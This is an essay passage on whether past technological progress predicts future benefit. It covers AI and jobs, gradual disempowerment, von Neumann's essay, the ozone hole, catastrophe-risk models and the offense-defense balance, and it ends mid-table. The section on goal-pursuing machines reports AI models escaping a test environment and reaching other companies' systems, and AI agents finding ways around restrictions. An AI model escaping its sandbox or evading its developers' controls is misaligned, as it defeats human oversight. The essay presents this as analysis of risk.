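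### Bargaining power and new kinds of work

In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson put more weight on politics. They argue that higher productivity raises wages only if employers want more workers and workers have enough bargaining power to claim part of the gain. Employers want more workers when a technology creates new tasks for people and doesn't just take over old ones. The cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from its seeds, made American cotton far more profitable, and planters used it to expand slavery. Acemoglu and Johnson credit the later improvement in Britain partly to railways and other industries that created new kinds of work, and partly to trade unions, a wider right to vote and laws on working conditions.

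Those laws came slowly. The Factory Act of 1833 banned factory work for children under nine, limited older children's hours and required employers to let them attend school. Stevenson says such rules began to turn higher output into better daily life. She also notes that life expectancy in England and Wales barely improved until the 1870s, because people had crowded into dirty, smoky cities. Someone born as the new technology was taking off could have finished their working life before people like them benefited much.

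Capital accumulated and reformers won new laws during the same decades, so it is hard to tell from the British record which mattered more. Slavery is good evidence for Acemoglu and Johnson's side, because it shows that an employer's need for labour helps workers only if they are free to refuse work. Cotton planters needed workers as badly as any factory owner did, yet the people they enslaved received almost nothing from the cotton boom.

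The two accounts lead to different forecasts. If Allen is right, people might suffer through a few bad decades and then share in the gains without any political change, as long as production still required their work. If Acemoglu and Johnson are right, they would also have to win the political contest again. But strikes work because employers lose money when people stop working, so a technology that reduced demand for human work would weaken unions just when workers most needed them.

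### Whether people could go the way of working horses

DeLong fears that computers may end the advantage human brains have had as controllers. He sees a problem with the standard economic reply that machines make goods cheaper, customers spend what they save on other things, and this spending creates jobs for the displaced workers. A century ago, he says, someone could have used the same reasoning to argue that there would always be work for horses. Although horses are strong, fast and fairly intelligent, their number in the United States peaked in about the 1910s, by his recollection, and then fell sharply, because an additional horse was no longer worth the cost of its feed and care.

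Many economists would answer with the principle of comparative advantage, which holds that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can do 10 units of legal research or provide 2 units of care, while a person can do 1 unit of either. Each unit of care means 5 fewer units of research if the machine provides it, but only 1 fewer if the person does, so it makes sense for the person to provide care and leave research to the machine.

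The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it doesn't guarantee any particular wage. An hour of the person's care replaces half an hour of the machine's time, so nobody will pay more for it than half an hour of machine time costs. If an hour of machine time costs $100, the person can earn up to $50 an hour. If people keep building machines until an hour costs $2, the person can earn at most $1. Comparative advantage protects wages only while the machines are scarce or expensive. Horses also had a comparative advantage in some work, but that work was worth less than their feed.

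Unlike horses, people can learn new trades, which should help them. When American farms needed fewer workers in the early twentieth century, families sent their children to high school, and the children moved into better-paid and less exhausting jobs. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two co-authors, whom DeLong quotes, expect that most workers will still have useful tasks even when machines can do much more than they do now. Customers may also prefer a human teacher, nurse or musician to a machine that performs equally well, and better engineering could not give the machine that advantage.

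Retraining works, however, only if there are tasks that machines can't learn sooner or do more cheaply than people. Earlier machines left many such tasks. A preference for human service could support many jobs, but the customers would need an income, and if most of them had lost their own jobs, it would have to come from property or public support. People's most important advantages over horses may therefore be that they can own the machines and vote on how to share what the machines produce.

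### Whether governments and firms will still need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose those advantages too. They describe a future in which artificial intelligence improves gradually and no machines plot to seize control, yet people still end up with little influence over their societies. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, cultures and states now serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
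2. People keep them this way partly through deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't function without human work and thought.
3. If AI does the work and the thinking, people will lose much of both kinds of influence.
4. Where companies or governments already profit from harming people, AI will help them do so more effectively.
5. Power in one area buys power in others. A rich company can lobby a government, for example, so losses in one area spread.
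6. People may eventually be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

One explanation for why states serve their citizens, which draws on the historian Charles Tilly, is that rulers needed taxes, soldiers and officials, so over time they had to offer something in return. A government that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI systems ran the economy, collected intelligence and controlled the weapons, a government would need none of this cooperation.

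This could happen without anyone intending it. A company that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and a country that did so would fear falling behind its neighbours. Kulveit and colleagues expect these pressures to grow as the systems improve.

The most important step is the claim that states treat people well because they need them. It is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues put it, "we have never seen its absence". The nearest precedents are countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments need less tax from their citizens and are often less accountable to them. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can evidently survive the loss of one reason rulers had for accepting them. Norway's government still relies on its citizens as workers, officials and soldiers, though, so its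 experience doesn't show what happens when a state needs them for almost nothing.

Rich democracies also spend large sums on pensioners, most of whom do no paid work. This counts against the claim that governments look after only those who are useful to them. But pensioners vote, their children work and pay taxes, and most workers expect to grow old themselves. It is less clear who would defend people's interests if hardly anyone were economically necessary.

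The argument also assumes that AI will be able to replace people in nearly every job, which some researchers doubt. If a few essential jobs still needed people, those workers could become very well paid and keep considerable leverage, though everyone else might not.

### Resistance, ownership and redistribution

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticizes *Gradual Disempowerment* for treating the public as onlookers. He says its feedback loops all make matters worse, whereas in history people notice what a technology is doing to them and organize against it. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on the use of AI. The workers now at risk are often skilled professionals, who may be better able to organize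 than weavers were. Jedlička also expects results to differ between countries, because the European Union, China and the United States have very different laws and institutions.

Jedlička is right that a smooth slide into powerlessness, with no serious opposition, is unlikely. But resistance protects people only if it succeeds, and he himself says that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. People would have the most leverage early on, while employers still needed them, but the danger might not be obvious yet. Kulveit and colleagues add that a government with automated surveillance and weapons could stop protests before they grew. Differences between countries could help if some found a good arrangement that others copied, but they could hurt if the countries that gave the most control to machines became the richest and strongest. Jedlička's alternative to a smooth slide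 is a period of serious social conflict, which offers little reassurance that the next increase in power will make life better.

People might also stop earning wages but live well from what they own or receive. Mokyr and his co-authors suggest that governments may need to supplement some workers' pay and provide basics such as food, housing and health care. If machines made these things very cheap, modest support would buy a lot. By the logarithmic formula, sharing a huge output widely would greatly raise average well-being.

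Ownership would work for those who own enough, but many people own little beyond a home and some savings. Owners can also lose influence in a fast-changing economy. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the English landed aristocracy, which was in a very strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Even so, many aristocrats stayed comfortable for generations after they stopped running the country.

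Redistribution has a different weakness. It makes citizens depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. A government that taxes workers needs their cooperation, but one that taxes machines and pays everyone an allowance could cut the allowance without losing revenue. Voters could prevent this as long as elections remained free and officials obeyed the results. The people of 1850 won much of their political power while they also had economic power, so we don't know how well political power would last without it.

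Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich or become richer but control a shrinking part of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to get even food and land, because machines can use those resources more profitably. Someone who measures progress by health and comfort could count relative disempowerment as a success while it lasted, but people would have no way to stop their comfort from ending.

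### What the labour market of 2026 shows

Some of these claims concern the distant future, but researchers can already look for early signs in employment. The largest effects they have found are among young workers in the United States. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records covering millions of people. They sorted occupations by how many of their tasks generative AI could do or assist with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace, compared with a gap of 15 percent a year earlier.

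Other details fit the idea that AI is responsible. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment is flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their work. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or allow for interest rates and remote work. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and firms have mainly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them.

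The researchers themselves also list good reasons for doubt. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI was widely used, and the effect is larger in their payroll sample than in national surveys. In the revised paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, they call their results early, descriptive indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, looked for the same problem in different data and didn't find it. They used the monthly household survey behind the official American unemployment rate and studied people aged 22 to 25 with a bachelor's degree. They chose June, July and August 2026 because new graduates look for work in those months, so a fall in hiring should be easiest to see then. The graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared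 with the previous four summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking raised the rate by nearly two percentage points but didn't change these findings.

Both American studies could be correct. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop instead, employment in an exposed occupation is lower, but unemployment is no higher. The household survey also includes far fewer young graduates than the payroll records, so it could miss a modest effect.

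The evidence from France is also mixed. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that firms using AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms, but that permanent hiring of young people had fallen most in occupations exposed to AI. Bertheau (2026), in *L'IA ne licencie pas (encore) les jeunes mais elle ne les embauche plus*, reports that permanent hiring of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed.

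Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) reports that Germany's ifo Institute found a 14 percent fall in full-time employment among people aged 20 to 24 in occupations highly exposed to AI, although total employment in those occupations grew. The article also covers a study of all 27 European Union countries by Eurofound, an EU agency, which used a measure of workers' actual AI use and found no disproportionate effect on the young. The share of newly hired young people who went into occupations with high AI use rose from 27.7 percent in 2019 to 30.3 percent in 2025.

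Canada's figures conflict with the American ones. According to HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, between 2022 and 2026 the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in the occupations least exposed to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in those where AI could most easily replace workers. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the researchers, said that tariffs, immigration and the after-effects of the pandemic make any effect of AI hard to isolate.

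Together, these studies make it plausible that some firms are hiring fewer beginners because of AI, and they show no general collapse in the demand for human work. They are weak evidence about the longer argument, because less than four years of data would have been far too little to predict how Engels' pause would end. Rising wages wouldn't refute *Gradual Disempowerment* either, because the paper includes a simple model in which wages rise as automation spreads and then collapse shortly before machines can do everything. A lasting fall in labour's share of national income, which has stayed near 60 percent in the United States for over a century, would be stronger evidence for the paper's argument, particularly if experienced workers also began to do worse.

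## How the same power can have different effects at larger scale

A coal fire warms a room and barely affects anyone outside it. In December 1952, still, cold air trapped the smoke from London's coal fires and factories over the city, and thousands of people died. The fires were ordinary, but there was more smoke than the air could carry away. A technology that does good at one scale can do harm at a larger one when its effects cross a threshold, like the curve in the earlier example, which rose throughout the historical record and then fell.

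*Emission to kill*, an article in Times Higher Education, reports that thirty years earlier most people still believed humans could pollute the air only around cities. By the time the article appeared, burning coal and oil released more than twice as much sulphur dioxide each year as all natural sources combined.

### Von Neumann and the size of the Earth

In *Can We Survive Technology?* (1955), the mathematician John von Neumann argued that industrial societies had been relying on a safety factor that was running out. He had worked on early computers and the hydrogen bomb, and was a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission when he wrote the essay. He reasoned in five steps.

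1. Cheaper energy, better control of machines and faster communication let people do things faster.
2. Human habits and reaction times hardly change, so people mostly used the extra speed to act over larger areas in the same time.
3. From the mid-eighteenth to the early twentieth century, industry could spread into new territory while the world became more integrated politically, and this absorbed the strains that new technology caused.
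4. The Earth has a fixed size, and the effects of technology are now approaching that size.
5. People therefore can't absorb further acceleration by spreading out, as they did before.

War was John von Neumann's clearest example. A large country could once lose a battle, retreat and recover. By 1940, he wrote, Russia was the only country in continental Europe large enough to survive a major defeat. He expected that nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been against the weapons of 1900. He attributed this danger to the power that makes technologies useful, rather than to particular inventions or mistakes, and he thought the most useful technologies could be the most destabilizing.

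Industrial countries often gained new territory by conquest, so they absorbed part of the strain von Neumann describes by passing it on to others. That makes the past look worse than he suggests, but it doesn't weaken his claim that there is nowhere left to spread. A better objection is that only territory has a physical limit. He called the world "undersized and underorganized", and people can still organize it better even though they can't enlarge it.

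### His doubts about banning dangerous technologies

Von Neumann doubted that people could suppress the most dangerous technologies and keep the rest. He argued that science and technology are so intertwined that, in the long run, stopping one line of progress would require stopping all of it. Useful and harmful techniques are also closely related. Governments that tried to keep military research secret succeeded for perhaps five years at a time, and a ban would have to last much longer than that.

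Any country that broke a ban could gain a military advantage, so someone would have to enforce it worldwide. But an authority able to do this could exist only if countries had already settled their disputes, so it could not be the means of settling them. Finally, he thought a ban on invention was so contrary to the spirit of industrial society that people would accept one only after the disasters they feared had happened, and that even the Second World War had not disillusioned them enough to accept it.

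Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, and he thought the practical reasons for doing so were stronger than ever. But the revulsion that followed the First World War had lasted only about twenty years. He concluded that "for progress there is no cure" and that the only safety lay in a long series of small, correct decisions, which would require patience, flexibility and intelligence. The forum post *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* quotes Scott Alexander's remark that this sounds like the smartest man in the world admitting he isn't sure what to do.

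Von Neumann's most hopeful reason for thinking people would manage was that humanity had passed similar tests before and seemed to have an inborn ability to do so. This version of the argument from past progress fits badly with the rest of his essay. If people passed earlier tests partly because they had room to expand, and that room is gone, their past success is weaker evidence that they will pass the next one.

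### How his forecasts turned out

Von Neumann looked ahead mainly to 1980, and in some cases a few decades further.

| What von Neumann expected | What happened |
|---|---|
| Energy might become free, like air, within a few decades | Nuclear reactors supply about a tenth of the world's electricity, and people still pay for it |
| Computers would control factories and help to plan the economy | They did, and they spread to almost everything else |
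| People would probably begin to intervene in the climate within a few decades, on a huge scale | People seed clouds in some places, but nobody controls the climate |
| More countries would acquire powerful weapons and make the situation harder to manage | Nine states have nuclear weapons, and none has used them in war since 1945 |

He refused to predict whether a great war would come before 1980, and none came. His record on particular technologies is mixed, which he might have expected, since he warned that most first guesses about the effects of new technology are wrong.

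His general claim that human activity would soon affect the whole Earth has held up better, though he overestimated how much of the effect would be intentional. He mentioned that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit, but he treated this mainly as a sign that people could learn to control the climate. He estimated, for example, that spreading dark material over ice fields would cost about as much as building a railway system. People have since warmed the Earth by more than two degrees Fahrenheit, mostly as a side effect of using energy.

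The record of bans since 1955 is also mixed. More than a hundred countries have joined the 1972 treaty against biological weapons, but the Soviet Union secretly kept a large weapons programme after signing it, much as von Neumann would have predicted. The ban on the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer went far better than his views would suggest.

### The ozone layer as a test case

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were a good invention by the standards of the 1930s. They don't burn and are barely toxic, so they made refrigerators safer, and manufacturers later used them in foams, solvents and spray cans. They are too stable to break down in the lower atmosphere. In 1973 the scientist James Lovelock and his colleagues found that the air still held nearly all of the two main CFCs ever made. They wrote that these gases posed "no conceivable hazard", as *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* recounts.

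A year later, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. The United States banned CFCs in spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew, and world production stayed at about a million tons a year. In 1982 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continuing to produce CFCs at the 1977 rate would eventually reduce the world's ozone by 5 to 7 percent, and the public lost interest.

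In 1985 the British Antarctic Survey reported that more than half of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. In *The Ozone Hole* (2004), Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, explains why nobody had predicted this. He lists five conditions that all had to hold. Among them, the air had to be colder than about −80°C so that icy particles could form, normally harmless chlorine compounds had to react on the surface of those particles, and sunlight then had to return after the polar night to set off the destruction.

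Ozone loss also grew faster than the amount of chlorine, because ozone breaks down at a rate proportional to the square of the concentration of chlorine monoxide, the reactive form of chlorine involved. While that concentration grew by 4 percent a year, ozone loss grew by about 8 percent. By Crutzen's figures, the stratosphere came to hold six times its natural amount of chlorine, which made the depletion 36 times as great. Each additional ton of the same chemical therefore did more damage than the one before, and a straight-line projection from the small early losses would have badly underestimated the later ones.

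People also found the damage to the ozone layer late. Guan, Santer and colleagues (2026), in *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, asked when scientists could first have detected it if they had always had today's satellites. To separate human effects from natural variation, they ran a model of atmospheric chemistry and climate 16 times from slightly different starting points. They found that the ozone loss would have been detectable high above the tropics from 1957, about thirty years before scientists discovered the ozone hole. The main cause then was carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent that people had used for decades before CFCs became common.

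At every latitude, the early loss was too small to detect in total ozone overhead, because natural variation in that total was at least twice as large. The loss stood out only in the layer where chlorine did the most damage and natural variation was small. Measuring the loss in that layer separately could therefore have given decades of extra warning, but only if someone examined the measurements. Science in School (2014) describes how Jonathan Shanklin, one of the discoverers of the ozone hole, worked through a backlog of handwritten ozone records that included the crucial 1970s.

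### How much of the outcome was luck

In his Nobel lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs* (1995), Crutzen considered what would have happened if industry had developed similar bromine compounds instead of CFCs. Bromine destroys ozone far more effectively than chlorine does. He thought people would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before scientists knew enough to identify the cause. In the abstract of another lecture, *Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1995*, he wrote that humanity had been "very lucky". When manufacturers chose CFCs in the 1930s, nobody knew that chlorine or bromine could harm the ozone layer.

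Once scientists understood the cause, governments acted quickly. In 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty that limited production of these chemicals and was later revised to ban CFCs. *Quantifying the ozone and ultraviolet benefits already achieved by the Montreal Protocol* describes several models of a world without the treaty, including one in which ozone-destroying chlorine grows by 3 percent a year until 2065 and very large ozone losses follow. Guan and colleagues find clear signs that the actual ozone layer has been recovering in the upper stratosphere since 2000. Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara (2020), in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy*, agree that the hole has begun to recover, but warn that unexpected new emissions of banned chemicals are undermining the treaty.

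Both sides of the dispute about progress can cite the ozone hole as evidence. *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* calls it both a textbook example of suddenly crossing a planetary boundary and a prominent example of a "speedy human response". A defender of progress can point out that researchers identified the main cause within about two years, manufacturers found substitutes, and countries cooperated without a world government. A sceptic can reply that experts called CFCs harmless, then forecast only a fraction of the damage, and that the time people had to correct these mistakes depended on which element manufacturers happened to use.

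The treaty is a counterexample to von Neumann's general claim, since countries suppressed one harmful technology and kept the rest of the chemical industry. It doesn't refute his narrower worry about weapons, because CFCs gave no country a military advantage. A ban was also fairly easy to monitor, since a few large companies made most CFCs, and substitutes were available for most uses. The case is good evidence that people can repair planetary damage, at least when it builds up slowly and they have cheap alternatives.

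### When more people can cause a catastrophe

Scale can also raise risk by giving more people the same ability. Suppose each of *N* actors has an independent chance *p* of causing a catastrophe in any year. The chance of a year without a catastrophe is (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>. If *p* is small, this is close to *e*<sup>−*Np*</sup>, and the expected wait for the first catastrophe is about 1/(*Np*) years. In the table, *p* is one in a million.

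| Actors | Expected wait | Chance of a catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 years | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 years | 10% |
| 10,000 | 100 years | 63% |
| 100,000 | 10 years | more than 99.9% |

The actors in the last row are no more reckless than those in the first, and each can do no more damage. A long safe period with 100 actors could therefore be followed by disaster soon after the number reached 100,000. This arithmetic underlies one version of the vulnerable world hypothesis, in which small groups gain destructive power.

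In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2017) used a model of this kind to estimate how long technological civilizations last. He calls the number of actors *E* and each one's yearly chance of ending the civilization *P*. The median survival time is about 0.7/(*EP*) years, and the average is always below 1/(*EP*). He thinks *E* is about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. As a rough guide to how large *E* could become, he counted the people who published scientific papers on genetic techniques over eight years. There were about 1.5 million, of whom about 180,000 had written five or more.

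If 10,000 actors each had a one in ten million chance per year of ending civilization, civilization would survive a median of about 700 years, but the chance that it had ended would reach 1 percent after ten years. Sotos concludes that humanity's median survival time could be decades to centuries, even on assumptions he considers optimistic.

This conclusion depends heavily on *P*, which nobody has measured. For 100,000 actors, the expected wait is 10 years if *P* is one in a million, but 10,000 years if it is one in a billion. The model also makes several strong assumptions:

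- Actors decide independently of one another.
- *E* and *P* stay constant.
- The first attempt always ends civilization.
- Near misses don't change anyone's behaviour.

The expected wait before someone acts depends heavily on whether people act independently. Suppose 100,000 actors each have a one-in-a-million chance of acting in any given year. The expected wait is about 10 years if they act independently, but about a million years if they would all act only in the same rare circumstances, such as a particular kind of war. Real people fall somewhere between these extremes, because they respond to some of the same events but also have private grievances and make their own mistakes.

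Sotos says that allowing *P* to vary around its average would only shorten survival, so his figures are a best case. This is true if some actors are known to be more dangerous than others, though the effect is tiny when *P* is small. But it is false if people are unsure how dangerous the whole group is. Suppose *P* is equally likely to be zero or two in a million for all 100,000 actors, which averages one in a million. The chance of surviving 50 years is then about 50 percent, compared with less than 1 percent if *P* were certainly one in a million.

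Differences between actors also matter because the danger may come from only a few of them. If ten people out of 100,000 each had a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster and the rest had none, the expected wait would still be 10 years. Denying those ten people access would remove the entire danger, but it is difficult to recognize them in advance.

Some assumptions make the model too optimistic. For example, it holds the number of actors constant, but that number would probably grow as the technology became cheaper. If it grew by 1 percent a year, a median survival time of 600 years would fall to about 190.

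People could develop defences, and Sotos allows for this by counting in *E* only the actors who can overcome existing ones. But he doubts that *E* would fall to zero and stay there, because attackers could turn to new methods, and each might need its own defence. If there were a million methods and people took a year to counter each one, the danger would last a million years. A defence also has to reach billions of people, and their leaders have to decide to use it in time.

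These are good reasons to expect defence to be hard. But the million-year calculation assumes that each defence stops only one method, and some defences work against many. Better ventilation, for example, makes it harder for many airborne germs to spread, including ones nobody has identified.

### When growth on both sides favours the defender

The model of many actors leaves out how attack and defence change as both become more powerful. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) studied what happens when attackers and defenders increase their investments in the same proportion. In two simple models, they found that this growth first helps the attacker and later the defender. This result is the main reason to think that a large increase in power need not favour people who want to do harm.

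For example, a wall along half of a border is almost useless because an attacker can go around it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as effective. As investment grows, the attacker at first gets better at exploiting gaps, but the number of places to attack is limited, and the defender eventually covers them all.

In one of their models, a software program has *N* flaws, and an attacker and a defender each find flaws at random in proportion to their effort. The attacker can use a flaw only if the defender hasn't found and repaired it. If both sides put in effort *x*, where one unit finds one flaw on average, the attacker ends up with *x*(1 − *x*/*N*) usable flaws. That number rises until each side has found half the flaws, then falls to zero when each has found them all.

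In the other model, armies fight along a border with ten possible points of attack. Each point has room for at most one unit of force, and an attacker needs more than twice the defender's local strength to break through. The defender has to spread out because it doesn't know where the attack will come. The table gives results calculated from the two models, assuming ten flaws and equal investment on both sides.

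| Investment by each side | Flaws only the attacker has found | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

An observer who saw only the first two rows would conclude that growth favours attackers. As with the two curves, the early results don't predict the later ones, but here the later results are the reassuring ones.

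Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this reversal.

- Full defence at any one point stops nearly every attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully defend every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can exploit a gap.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and succeeds to some degree if it gets through anywhere.

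The second condition often determines which side benefits, and it doesn't always hold. In a simple model of missile defence, one interceptor meets each missile and has a fixed chance of missing. If that chance is 10 percent, ten missiles produce one hit on average, and a thousand produce a hundred. Hits increase even though the defender adds interceptors in proportion, so growth on both sides keeps favouring the attacker. The defender might eventually surround the target with a solid screen of interceptors, but Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is practical, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

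Software may satisfy the condition if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers add new ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore think automated tools for finding flaws could help attackers at first and defenders later. They leave germs and terrorism for future work, so they don't directly answer Sotos. They also assume that both sides' investments grow together, but a defender who is slow to notice a new danger may fall behind.

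Even when the balance shifts back to the defender, people have to live through the period when it favours attack. People disagree about how bad that period would be. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states fare worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to keep the peace and any wars are large. A very large advantage for attackers makes war more likely but also shorter and cheaper. This result applies to wars between states, and gives little reason to worry less about an attack that would end civilization.

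Multiplying *p* by the share of attempts that get through adds defences to the model of many actors. If each of 100,000 actors had a one-in-a-million chance of making an attempt each year, a defence that stopped 99 percent of attempts would lengthen the expected wait for a successful one from 10 years to 1,000. If the number of actors then rose to ten million, the wait would fall back to 10 years.

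## Whether new technologies differ in kind from old ones

Every new technology differs from the old ones in some way, but most of the differences have no effect on whether it does good. When railways replaced steam engines with diesel ones, a driver could still stop the train and a passenger could still refuse to buy a ticket. A novelty weakens the argument from past progress only if it removes a condition on which earlier good outcomes depended. Someone who claims that a technology differs in kind therefore has to do four things:

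1. Name a condition that held during earlier increases in power.
2. Show that the good outcomes depended on it.
3. Show that the new technology removes it.
4. Show that nothing else does the same job.

If a new technology removes a condition that past successes depended on, it won't necessarily do harm, but those successes are little evidence about its effects. Suppose increases in power do good 95 percent of the time while the condition holds, and a forecaster sees a 10 percent chance that a new technology removes it. Because the record doesn't cover cases without the condition, the overall chance of a good result could be anywhere from 85.5 to 95.5 percent. If the chance of removal is 50 percent, the range is 47.5 to 97.5 percent. To predict harm, the forecaster needs separate evidence about what the technology will do.

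### Effects that people cannot undo

The philosopher Hans Jonas argued in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979) that modern technology had changed the nature of human action. Earlier moral codes dealt with acts whose effects were nearby and short-lived, and nobody had to worry about nature as a whole. The effects of modern technology spread across the planet and last far into the future. They also accumulate, so each generation acts in conditions that earlier ones have altered, and past experience becomes a poor guide. Jonas contrasted this with evolution, which works in small steps and can therefore tolerate many mistakes, since no single one puts everything at risk.

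Past progress depended on people being able to undo their mistakes, or at least stop and recover. Engineers learned from bridges that fell down, and doctors from treatments that failed. Some modern technologies take away that ability. Part of the carbon dioxide from burning coal and oil will stay in the air for thousands of years, so people who find the warming worse than they expected can't restore the old climate just by giving up these fuels.

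But people made irreversible changes long before modern technology. The first settlers of New Zealand hunted the moa, a giant flightless bird, to extinction within a couple of centuries. Jonas also stressed that future people have no say in decisions that affect them, but they never have had one. Farming, for example, has shaped the lives of hundreds of generations who had no say in its adoption. This part of his case fails the test, because earlier good outcomes can't have depended on future people having a say. The main change is that people can now do much more irreversible damage, which is von Neumann's point about the fixed size of the Earth.

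Jonas concluded that when humanity's existence is at stake, people should give more weight to a bad forecast than to a good one. But refusing a technology can also have irreversible effects, such as the death of a child who needed a vaccine. Jonas could answer that he meant the rule only for threats to humanity as a whole. Even then, people who follow the rule have to judge which threats are likely, because an imaginative critic can describe how almost any powerful technology might end humanity.

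### Machines that copy themselves

In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a 2000 article in Wired, Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, proposed another way in which new technologies differ from old ones. He worried that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) might create products that can copy themselves. One self-copying machine can become many, he pointed out, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He thought people should give up some lines of research.

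The relevant condition is that a harm grows only as fast as people add to it, and stops growing when they stop. The ozone treaty worked because the harmful chemicals came from factories, which governments could close. The table compares a factory that makes one device a day with a device that copies itself once a day, with both starting from one device.

| Days before anyone intervenes | Devices, with a factory | Devices, with self-copying |
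|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8 | 128 |
| 14 | 15 | about 16,000 |
| 30 | 31 | about 1.1 billion |

If a factory makes devices at a constant rate, waiting a month instead of a week to respond leaves about four times as many of them to deal with. If the devices copy themselves and double in number every day, the same delay leaves about eight million times as many. A society that usually takes months to respond to a new hazard could therefore handle the factory easily but could hardly handle the self-copying devices. In practice, growth would slow as the devices used up their materials and energy, but that might happen too late to help.

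Joy's proposal passes the test better than Jonas's, although self-copying is ancient. In 1859 a landowner released about two dozen rabbits in southern Australia. By 1950 there were perhaps 600 million, after roughly 25 doublings, and people reduced the number only by releasing a virus, which also copied itself. The record therefore contains relevant cases, including germs and invasive species as well as very useful things such as crops and live-virus vaccines. This mixed group is a better starting point than the history of industry for forecasting the effects of an engineered organism.

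Joy's warning that tiny self-copying machines could devour the living world got the most attention, but nothing close to that has happened. He took the idea from the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler and Chris Phoenix later argued that factories could build things from molecules without any machines that copy themselves in the wild. Joy's worry about genetic engineering has held up better, because biologists work with organisms that can already copy themselves.

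### Machines that pursue goals

Writers on AI often point to another condition, that a safety measure keeps working because the hazard doesn't adapt to it. A boiler can't find a way around its safety valve, but an AI agent, a program that chooses its own steps towards a goal it is given, may find steps that its developers meant to rule out.

In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Prepare ordinary workers for how AI will change their careers* (2026), an engineer writes that when they developed software, a program in a test environment could use only the data and systems it had been given. In 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and reached other companies' systems. The columnist doubts most predictions of doom, but says these models broke assumptions that had once seemed basic. The models only had to be capable enough to find a way around the restrictions, whether or not they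 were conscious.

Past machines did not pursue goals, but people have long had to control things that do, including employees, companies, armies and rats. Tax inspectors, for example, expect some taxpayers to look for loopholes. The controls that work on people may not work on machines that pursue goals, because those controls rely partly on people needing sleep, fearing prison and being unable to copy themselves.

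Some researchers also expect AI systems to design better AI systems, which would in turn design even better ones. Thompson (2026) writes in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that this would have no precedent. Cars, for example, changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets. He reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a 60 percent chance of this kind of self-improvement by 2028. If it happened, people might not have time to understand one version before the next arrived. But Clark's figure is one person's estimate, and even a very fast AI designer would still have to obtain computers and test its work.

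### Warnings that failed

The obvious objection to all three proposals is that people in every period have thought their technology unprecedented. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution columnist remarks that each generation seems to believe it has invented the technology that will either save or destroy humanity. The table lists some well-known warnings from the past century that did not come true.

| Warning | What happened | What people did |
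|---|---|---|
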